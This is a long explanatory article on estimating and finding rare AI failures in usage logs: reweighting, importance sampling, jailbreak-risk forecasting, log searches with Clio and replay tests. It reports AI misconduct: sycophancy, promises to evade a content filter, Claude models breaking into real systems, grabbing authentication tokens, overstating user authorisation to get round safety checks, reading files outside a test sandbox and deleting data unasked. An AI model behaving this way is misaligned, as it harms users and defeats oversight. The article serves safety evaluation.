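The corrected rate is the weighted average of the outcomes. In the BlenderBot example with a 5 percent target, each reply in an adversarial conversation gets a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.29, or 0.17, and each reply in a standard conversation gets 0.95 ÷ 0.71, or 1.34. The result is again 0.68 percent. Weights let a developer define groups by several characteristics at once, such as country, activity and type of task, and use the same weights for every failure it tracks.

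Reweighting assumes that the sampled users in each group have the same failure rate as the users they represent. The Copilot data make this doubtful for early adopters. Occasional users from the first months seem to represent later occasional users poorly, and a developer can't add a group for people who haven't joined yet.

The target mix is also uncertain before a public release, because the target population doesn't exist yet. One reasonable response is to compute the rate for several mixes. With BlenderBot's group rates, an adversarial share between 5 and 30 percent gives an overall rate between 0.68 and 1.13 percent, and many decisions would be the same anywhere in that range.

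Weighting also reduces precision. A common measure of the loss is the statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the BlenderBot example it is 78 percent of the actual sample, a modest loss. The loss is much larger when the log is more lopsided. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 turns come from boundary-pushers, who will make up only 5 percent of later traffic. Each of the other 1,000 turns then gets a weight of 9.5, and the effective sample size is about 1,100. The developer has paid to collect and grade 10,000 turns, but the resulting estimate is little more precise than one based on the 1,000 ordinary turns alone.

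If a group is missing from the log altogether, no correction is possible, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. A preview open only to adults can't show how a chatbot behaves with children. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) state the general condition that a task's frequency in the target population, divided by its frequency in the sample, must be known and must never exceed some fixed limit. Testers who draw tasks from a known distribution can meet this condition by drawing a set fraction of them at the rates expected in real use. Li and colleagues note that beta testers' tasks may differ from those of the eventual public. Since beta testers choose their own tasks, a developer would usually have to guess the ratio. To estimate prevalence, the developer might learn more from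 a few thousand randomly invited people than from a much larger number of enthusiasts.

### Why the same bias helps discovery

A log full of boundary-pushers is a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary users meet a failure, but it is a good place to find one. If a failure occurs at a rate of *p* per turn, the chance of missing it in *n* independent turns, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 percent at approximately

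*n* = 3 ÷ *p*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If boundary-pushers trigger a failure once in 10,000 turns, a developer needs 30,000 of their turns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If ordinary users trigger it once in 10 million turns, the developer needs 30 million of theirs.

Even a small minority of boundary-pushers can greatly raise the overall failure rate. If they supply 5 percent of the turns in a mixed log, the failure occurs about once in 196,000 turns overall, and a developer has a 95 percent chance of seeing it within roughly 590,000 turns. Boundary-pushers would cause 98 percent of these failures. The failure would still matter for everyone else, since at a billion turns a day ordinary users would run into it about 100 times.

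The advantage depends on boundary-pushers triggering the failure more often than other people do. That is plausible for forbidden content, which they ask for on purpose, but much less so for bad advice that emerges over weeks of sincere conversation about an illness. A log dominated by boundary-pushers would be a worse place to look for that kind of failure than a log of other people's conversations.

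If no failure occurs in *n* turns, the same rule puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that language models recognise but fail to produce, applies this to 21 unsuccessful attempts, after which the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent.

In practice 3 ÷ *p* is a minimum, because it assumes that turns are independent, and copies of the same jailbreak aren't. Failures can also go unnoticed. When Williams and colleagues planned an audit of about 700,000 OpenAI conversations, they assumed that it would reliably catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if there were at least ten examples. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, the audit could reliably find misbehaviour down to a rate of about 1 in 35,000. If one occurrence of a single failure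 had been enough, the limit would have been about 1 in 233,000.

A developer deciding whether to release a system may care less about any particular failure than about the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind. A classic estimate of this chance, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is roughly 4 percent. Li and colleagues developed a version that stays valid even if a developer checks the figure after every session and stops when it is low enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind had fallen below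 10 percent. As with any rate, the guarantee covers only the mix of tasks that the developer sampled from.

### Sampling risky cases on purpose

A developer can also deliberately sample risky cases more often, then correct for this by weighting the results. It knows the exact weights because it set the sampling probabilities, but it never knows them for early adopters, because they chose to join.

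Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A model first gives each post a risk score. Posts with more views and higher scores are more likely to enter the sample, and a small minimum keeps every post's chance above zero. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and Pinterest divides each result by that post's probability of selection to calculate the estimate. Because the score affects only which posts get checked, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

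Suppose a chatbot's log has a million turns, and a crude classifier flags 10,000 of them as risky. The developer can check 10,000 turns, so it samples 5,000 from the flagged group and 5,000 from the other 990,000. Each sampled turn represents 2 turns in the log if it was flagged and 198 if it wasn't. If the developer finds 100 failures among the flagged turns and none among the others, it estimates 200 failures in the log, a rate of 0.02 percent. A uniform sample of 10,000 turns would have contained about two failures, too few for a useful estimate.

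But a single failure among the unflagged turns would add 198 to the estimate and almost double it, so the method works well only if the classifier catches nearly all the failures. If it misses a third of them, the estimate is hardly more precise than one from a uniform sample, although the developer will have many more failures to study.

Leaving out the weights would be worse, because the raw failure rate in the sample of 10,000 is 1 percent, which is fifty times the weighted estimate and describes no real population. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from their past chats, avoids this mistake. Only 40 of the 1,169 usable messages in a random sample required memory of earlier conversations, so the researchers searched for and found another 364. They used the extra messages to compare models but excluded them from every rate describing the traffic.

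Errors by the grader, the model or person that decides whether a response is a failure, can overwhelm a rare rate even when the sampling is perfect. If 0.1 percent of responses are failures and the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the good ones, about half of the apparent failures are false alarms. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*),

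where *f* is the share of good items that the grader flags and *s* is the share of real violations that it catches. The developer has to estimate both from items that people have labelled carefully, and for a rare failure a tiny mistake in *f* changes the answer a great deal.

Failures can also be rare because language models choose their words partly at random, so a log records only one of the many answers a prompt could have produced. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 percent got at least one. A logged refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse again.

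Answering every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues instead altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer ten times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a tenth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 to have a good chance of producing one harmful answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts compute towards unfinished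 answers that seem likely to end in failure, which removes the need for a second version.

Importance sampling has the same weakness as reweighting a log. If the unsafe version can't produce an answer that the original can, no weighting can account for that answer, so Angell and colleagues blended the two models. Their method also accounts only for chance in the model's answers, not for which prompts people will send. This matters because small changes in wording had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19 percent.

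In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk from prompts that nobody has sent yet. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, then extended the trend among the ten most dangerous to larger numbers of prompts, instead of oversampling risky prompts and weighting them down. The trend follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 produces a bad answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of about 0.2 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000, and another step gives 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000.

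In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such rough forecasts could still be enough to warn a developer that a system which passed a small beta test will probably fail at scale. The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from historical traffic or a small beta test, but warn that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for more capable models. A forecast built on early adopters' prompts would therefore reflect any bias in those prompts.

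## How developers search usage logs for failures

A developer can count or forecast only the failures it already knows about. It has to find others in its usage logs, but a popular chatbot's logs grow far faster than staff could read them. Developers therefore narrow the logs down in stages. They choose a signal of possible failure, pull out the conversations that show it, and judge whether the system failed. Then they group similar cases, work out which groups are new, and write tests for the confirmed failures.

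### Choosing a signal

A single word can be a sign of a failure. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, and the company began checking the chatbot's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

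Developers can easily count a word across a whole log, but somebody has to suspect the word first. The count also couldn't show whether the habit mattered. OpenAI decided that it "did not look especially alarming", and Northeastern Global News (2026) describes mentions of goblins spreading over the next few months. The company and its users noticed a bigger rise after GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found a first link to the cause. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* connects it with a feature for customising the chatbot's personality. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a worse habit could grow from one version to the next in the same way while its rate still looked small.

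The user's mood is a broader signal, because many different failures can upset people. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI in which language models read old ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations where the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

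In one of them, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all of their data. Sheahan points out that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that reply.

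If violations are twice as common in conversations where sentiment worsens, reviewers who read only those conversations find violations twice as fast as they would in the others, but they can still miss most of them. For example, if sentiment worsens in 10 percent of conversations, those conversations contain 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent, of all violations, and the reviewers never see the other 82 percent. The doubled rate may also be partly a result of the method, since a model that has just labeled a user as unhappy might be more likely to flag the chatbot's behavior.

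Many failures leave the user satisfied. People enjoy flattery, and they don't complain about a false answer if they believe it. Successful boundary-pushing is also easy to miss. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT kept guaranteeing that its prompts would get past a content filter, and the user became frustrated because the prompts didn't work. If they had worked, the user would have had no reason to complain, and the conversation probably wouldn't have turned up in the search.

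### When users liked the failure

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows a risk of relying on users' approval. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse.

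Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their responses with those of people using the old one. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, which mostly measure what users like. Thumbs ratings had also helped to train the update, so the test partly checked the model against the same signal that had pushed it towards flattery. A favourable result was therefore weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

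OpenAI also has experienced model designers chat with each new version to see whether it behaves as it should. It informally calls these chats "vibe checks". Some testers felt that this version was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over these testers' judgment.

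That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens. But even without blocking the launch, the testers' doubts could have prompted a search of the trial conversations for excessive praise or agreement, much as one researcher's hunch later led to the count of goblins.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of bad behaviour could affect many people. Late on the Sunday after the launch, before starting the full rollback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It then committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy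 to its release process.

It also planned an occasional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before release and give direct feedback. They would probably be keen early adopters, who are good at noticing odd behaviour but a poor guide to whether other people would mind it.

### Pulling out the candidates

Having a language model read every conversation in a large log is slow and expensive, so developers often run a cheap filter first and give the model only the conversations it flags. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. It covered records of tests and training rather than user logs, but the method would be the same. Anthropic was looking for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. It first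 scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2 percent of the total.

An earlier search by Anthropic was much narrower. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, but the agent missed a set in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. Staff found that set, and a fourth incident in it, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that independently tests AI models. A better model reading the 141,000 transcripts would not have found the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them.

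The larger search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. If a search catches each incident independently with probability *r*, it catches all four with probability *r*⁴, which is 5 percent when *r* is 0.47. This result therefore doesn't rule out a search that misses half of such incidents. The known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because staff could choose the filter with them in mind. A developer can check its filter more directly by reviewing a random sample of what the filter rejected, although the sample would usually miss very rare failures too.

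A filter that uses little compute can also learn from a model that uses more. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method called LASER that combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, simple formulas that estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category. The classifiers work on embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. LASER's full name describes the sampling as recursive, so the reasoning model's verdicts on one batch presumably help the classifier choose the next. This should find more examples of a failure once the model has recognised a few, but it could also keep leading the search back to failures like the ones it started with.

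### Judging the candidates

A grader then has to decide which candidates are real failures. To compare language models in this role, Sheahan put together real conversations and attacks by human testers, with a higher proportion of bad behaviour than in ordinary traffic. The comparison used each model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of real failures that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

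F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

GPT-5 scored higher than OpenAI's earlier model o3, which scored higher than o1. Each model also rated the severity of failures from 0 to 7, and the newer models' ratings were closer to those of human experts. Giving a model more time to think helped less than using a better model. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this kind of audit. This suggests that searching old logs again with newer models could find failures that earlier searches missed.

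A grader's precision will look better on such a test set than it is in ordinary traffic. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of good conversations. About 95 percent of its flags are correct if half of the test set is bad, but only about 15 percent are correct in real traffic if 1 percent of conversations are bad. A developer searching for new failures can accept this, since people can check the flagged cases and discard the mistakes.

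### Separating useful probes from bad-faith feedback

User feedback can help a grader, but some users give false feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using small classifiers far weaker than today's graders. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 examples that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe, about ten per user. In one experiment, the classifier's error rate rose from 4 percent when all users labelled everything correctly to 31 percent when half of them were instead trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

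To filter out false labels, Ju and colleagues split the examples into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this until every example had a prediction. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, they discarded everything from that user. They then removed any remaining examples whose labels disagreed with the predictions.

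Filtering out individual examples and also discarding whole users' data cut the error rate from 31 to 12 percent. Filtering only individual examples brought it down to 19 percent, and discarding only whole users' data brought it to 23 percent. The combination probably worked best because trolls tend to reoffend but also tell the truth some of the time. Even removing all the trolls' data and no one else's left an error rate of 8 percent, because the classifier then had fewer examples to learn from.

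The same filter raised the error rate from 21 to 28 percent against what Ju and colleagues called "gaslight trolls", who supplied only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The messages were also deliberately hard to recognise as unsafe, for example because they contained no swear words. Ju and colleagues suspected that the filter failed partly because the data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The filter relied on a model trained on the same data, and that model could not learn that these labels were wrong.

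The researchers also tested filtering on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. An existing safety classifier scored each message, and crowdworkers judged which ones were troll-like. Filtering identified the troll-like messages better when it also used the scores of the user's other messages than when it scored each message separately. This is some evidence that the pattern holds outside simulations, but the sample was small and included users of only one chatbot.

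Searching for safety failures has a different aim from training a classifier, so throwing out a troll's data can be a mistake. The gaslight trolls' labels were worthless, but their messages were well suited to testing whether a classifier can recognise veiled abuse. A developer could keep the messages and have a reliable grader relabel them. The grader could also check replies that received a thumbs-down, since the BlenderBot 3 deployment showed that even honest users flag many acceptable replies.

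### Grouping conversations with Clio

Thousands of confirmed failures may come from a handful of causes, and some problems are visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that sorts conversations without preset categories.

Clio first extracts each conversation's attributes, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. It can compute some directly, such as the number of turns, and uses a language model to write others, such as a short description of the task. Clio then turns one written facet from each conversation into an embedding and groups the embeddings by *k*-means clustering. This method starts with *k* centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

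A language model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. To make thousands of groups manageable, Clio clusters them into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad categories at the top. An analyst can start from a category such as writing assistance, move down to a narrower group like dark comedy writing, and colour the groups by another attribute, such as how often Claude refused.

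Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it placed 94 percent in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Real conversations are less tidy, and the researchers warn that those with several topics or a rare one may be put in a group that fits them badly. Clio normally drops small groups to protect privacy, but for safety work Anthropic skips that step and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to individual accounts.

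### What Anthropic found with Clio in 2024

In one group, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic investigated further and found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. A grader that judged each conversation separately could not have recognised this network, however accurate it was. In another group, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Anthropic also found several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. After staff investigated, it removed the accounts in all of these cases.

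In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and used Clio to look for risks that its own tests had missed. Everyone using the feature in its first weeks was an early adopter, so this comes closest to the search a developer would run after a preview. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team refined its protections and acted against some accounts, but don't describe any particular failure that the search revealed. Anthropic ran a similar search before that year's US elections and found many harmless questions about politics and some misuse, mostly people producing campaign material.

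Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers looked for mistakes and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their CVs, programmers asking security-related questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do.

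The classifiers had also missed content that Anthropic prohibits, including many translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31 percent in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures don't measure how often Claude produced the forbidden text, because it may have refused even when no classifier raised a flag. The comparison also relies on Claude's scores being correct, so some apparent classifier errors may have been Claude's.

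Most of these findings are about what users did or what the classifiers missed, rather than bad answers from Claude, partly because the conversations were grouped by the user's task. This puts spammers together but scatters a failure that appears in many tasks, such as inventing facts. To find such failures, a developer could cluster descriptions of what went wrong, as Sheahan did with the failures that OpenAI's models had diagnosed.

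Clustering is also a bad way to find a failure that has happened only once. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. Many of the most inventive boundary-pushers will do something no other user has done, and their conversations may be hard to notice in a large cluster with a generic title. It makes sense for staff to read the most severe cases individually before clustering the rest.

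### Deciding what is new

A group of failures may be new because nobody has described the behaviour before, or because the developer knew of it but never tested for it. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was a known risk that went untested. OpenAI had been discussing it for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch tests covered none of this. Developers would find such gaps better by comparing new failures with the tests a model must pass before release than by asking whether anyone has heard of the behaviour.

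Developers can also compare versions of a model. Sheahan's clusters reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5's failures involved a less colloquial tone more often than GPT-4o's did, which matched users' complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. Sheahan reasonably presents this as a check that the method detects real differences. It doesn't show how many unfamiliar failures the method would catch, since there is no list of those to compare with.

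A change in the mix of users can raise a failure rate, so a before-and-after comparison is more convincing if the developer compares similar kinds of conversation or gives both versions of the model the same prompts.

### Failures that a developer's own staff meet first

Some of the earliest users of a new model work for the company that built it, and their sessions can reveal failures before the public has access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model was sometimes too quick to act without permission when operating a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's account of how, during internal pilot use, the model aggressively tried to obtain authentication tokens, which programs use to prove they have access.

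For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour round of safety tests before staff could use the model as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's safety assessment, these tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic found only by monitoring how its staff used the model. The company plans to repeat and improve the tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released that September, describes further cases. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses.

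At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 500 similar tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of showing the behaviour. A well-designed test can have a much higher chance if it puts the model in situations where it is more likely to break the rules, but its designers have to think of those situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests include few very long tasks and few tasks with several agents working together. The rate applies to Anthropic's staff, who probably give the model different work from most customers.

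Internal monitoring also has gaps. An outside tester, not Anthropic, noticed the new model reading files beyond its test environment. The tester investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same loophole. Searching older records for a known failure can show that it began well before anyone noticed.

### Turning a failure into a test

OpenAI describes the usual tests before release as a mix of artificial prompts, prompts written by hand, and real prompts chosen for being difficult. A confirmed failure from a log can supply one of these real prompts. In the Excel macro case, the test would contain the conversation up to the user's ambiguous request but not the later complaint, which would give the answer away. The grader would need a rule, for instance that a model passes if it asks which cells to delete or writes code that doesn't destroy anything.

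Before adding the test, the developer should run the old model on it many times, because the logged answer may have been a rare one. If the model deletes the rows in one answer out of 50, 20 repetitions have a two-thirds chance of showing no failure, so a run without failures doesn't show that the original report was mistaken. The developer should also vary the request, perhaps by asking for a database command instead of a macro, so that a later model can't pass just by learning the right response to one prompt. A few clear requests to delete whole rows are also worth adding, because a model that always asks for confirmation would pass the original test but annoy users.

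This works best when the failure depends mainly on the conversation. For an agent, the developer also needs the files and tools it was working with, or a convincing imitation of them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for destructive actions in an artificial environment, and the model's system card also lists a second evaluation that used resampling. An artificial environment lets the tester set up a particular temptation and see exactly what the agent destroys. Starting from recorded work keeps more of the disorder of a real project, but the agent may try something that didn't happen in the original session, and the recording won't contain the result.

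## Testing a new model on stored conversations

A test built from one logged failure can show only whether a new model repeats that failure. To learn how often the new model will fail in ordinary use, and whether it will fail in ways the old one never did, a developer can have it answer the last message in each of a large random sample of stored conversations. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation, and in June 2026 Williams and colleagues published the most thorough test of it so far.

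Three of the researchers, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, wrote an earlier paper in December 2025, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The later study reuses its categories of misaligned behaviour with slight refinements.

### From stored conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT while people are still using GPT-5.2. It draws user messages uniformly at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and removes everything later, including GPT-5.2's answer. GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer. Williams and colleagues call this a replay and write it as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that answers on the left and the source of the prefixes on the right.

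An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. The team adds any new kinds to the list, then settles on a grader for each category, which is a fixed set of instructions to a language model. The share of replayed answers that a grader flags is the forecast rate for its category. After release, the team runs the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

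Freezing the graders keeps a change in measurement from looking like a change in the model, but it doesn't make the graders correct. Suppose 2 in 100,000 answers are bad, and the grader flags those 2 and wrongly flags another 10, both in the replay and in real traffic. The forecast and the outcome will both be 12 in 100,000, although the true rate is 2 in 100,000. The check after release therefore measures how well a replay predicts the grader's flags.

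The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern forbidden or sensitive content, such as hate, graphic violence and answers that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

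The team sampled uniformly, but only from the chats of people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone planning to push ChatGPT's limits might well choose a temporary chat, so the sample may contain less boundary-pushing than ChatGPT conversations as a whole.

### A uniform sample against a set of past failures

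OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which it uses in launch decisions. It built the test from real conversations, choosing prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Comparing the two methods is a good way to test whether data weighted heavily towards past failures can still predict behavior in ordinary use.

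Williams and colleagues made the comparison in nine content categories for each of three model changes: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In each of the 27 cases, they checked whether the method had correctly predicted that the real failure rate would rise or fall.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Uniform sample correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
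| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The uniform sample did better only on the large changes. On the small ones, neither method did much better than chance, but this matters less because a developer has little reason to delay a launch over a small change.

The gap of 12 to 7 is also less solid than it looks. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change and was marked wrong. The replays got all three right, but in samples of about 200,000 turns, the published extremism rates correspond to one flagged answer against two, or three against two. A single different answer could have turned any of these successes into a tie. Without extremism, the uniform sample was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in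 7. Still, Challenging Prompts' ties on extremism show a weakness of fixed tests, which can't rank models once they all pass.

The 1.5× cut-off is based on the actual outcome, which a developer doesn't know before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the resulting 92 percent among its key points without that condition, but explains the condition further down. Based on the rounded published rates, the replays forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases. They had the direction right in 10 of these, but only 7 of the changes were that large. A forecast of a sharp rise is a good reason to investigate, though the rise may turn out to be small.

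Most of the cases were also retrospective. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates only for GPT-5.4. Four of the 13 large changes come from that part of the study. Forecasts from the uniform sample were right for all four, while those from Challenging Prompts were right for two. Across all nine GPT-5.4 categories, each method's forecasts were right seven times.

### Two wrong predictions

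One mistaken prediction from Challenging Prompts was that violent wrongdoing, in which a model goes along with a request related to violent harm or crime, would increase when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The share of unsafe answers on the test rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, but the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. The replayed rates were too low for both models, at 26.1 and 14.3, but they also fell.

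Both measurements could be accurate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 turns contains a prompt as hard as those in the test. In 100,000 turns, those 100 prompts would produce 1.8 failures with GPT-5 and 4.1 with GPT-5.1, while the other turns would produce 33.4 and 15.6. GPT-5.1 would then be worse than GPT-5 on the hardest requests and much better on the rest. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the rise in failures on hard prompts may have been chance, but a developer can't learn from a test of hard prompts how a model handles other requests.

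When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the real rate of sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 turns, but the rate in the replayed uniform sample fell from 100.3 to 92.1. In a sample of 200,000 turns, that is a fall from about 201 flagged answers to 184. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20, so the replay is better read as showing no clear change. On Challenging Prompts, the unsafe share rose from 3.9 to 6.7 percent, in the same direction as the real rate.

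Collecting difficult prompts allows a fairly small test to detect a change in a model's behaviour. In this case, a model fails one in every 15 to 25 of them, compared with roughly one in every 1,000 ordinary turns. The change will match the one in ordinary use only if the model's behaviour on hard and easy requests moves in the same direction. A set drawn from one model's failures may also make its successor look better than it is, because the successor could fail on requests that the set doesn't cover.

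OpenAI selected Challenging Prompts for their difficulty, regardless of who wrote them, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about early adopters. A log from a preview would probably contain unusually many difficult prompts, but also many ordinary ones, since about three quarters of the early conversations with BlenderBot 3 were standard. Forecasts based on it might be less misleading than those based only on past failures.

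A direct test would replay prefixes from a system's first users and from a random sample of later ones, then compare the forecast from each group with the rates among the wider public. Williams and colleagues didn't divide users this way. Their check on GPT-5.4 also ran from 7 to 21 days after its release, so it left out people who tried the model in its first week and then lost interest.

### Forecasting the exact rate

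A failure rate from a uniform sample can serve directly as a forecast. A score on Challenging Prompts has to be converted first. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

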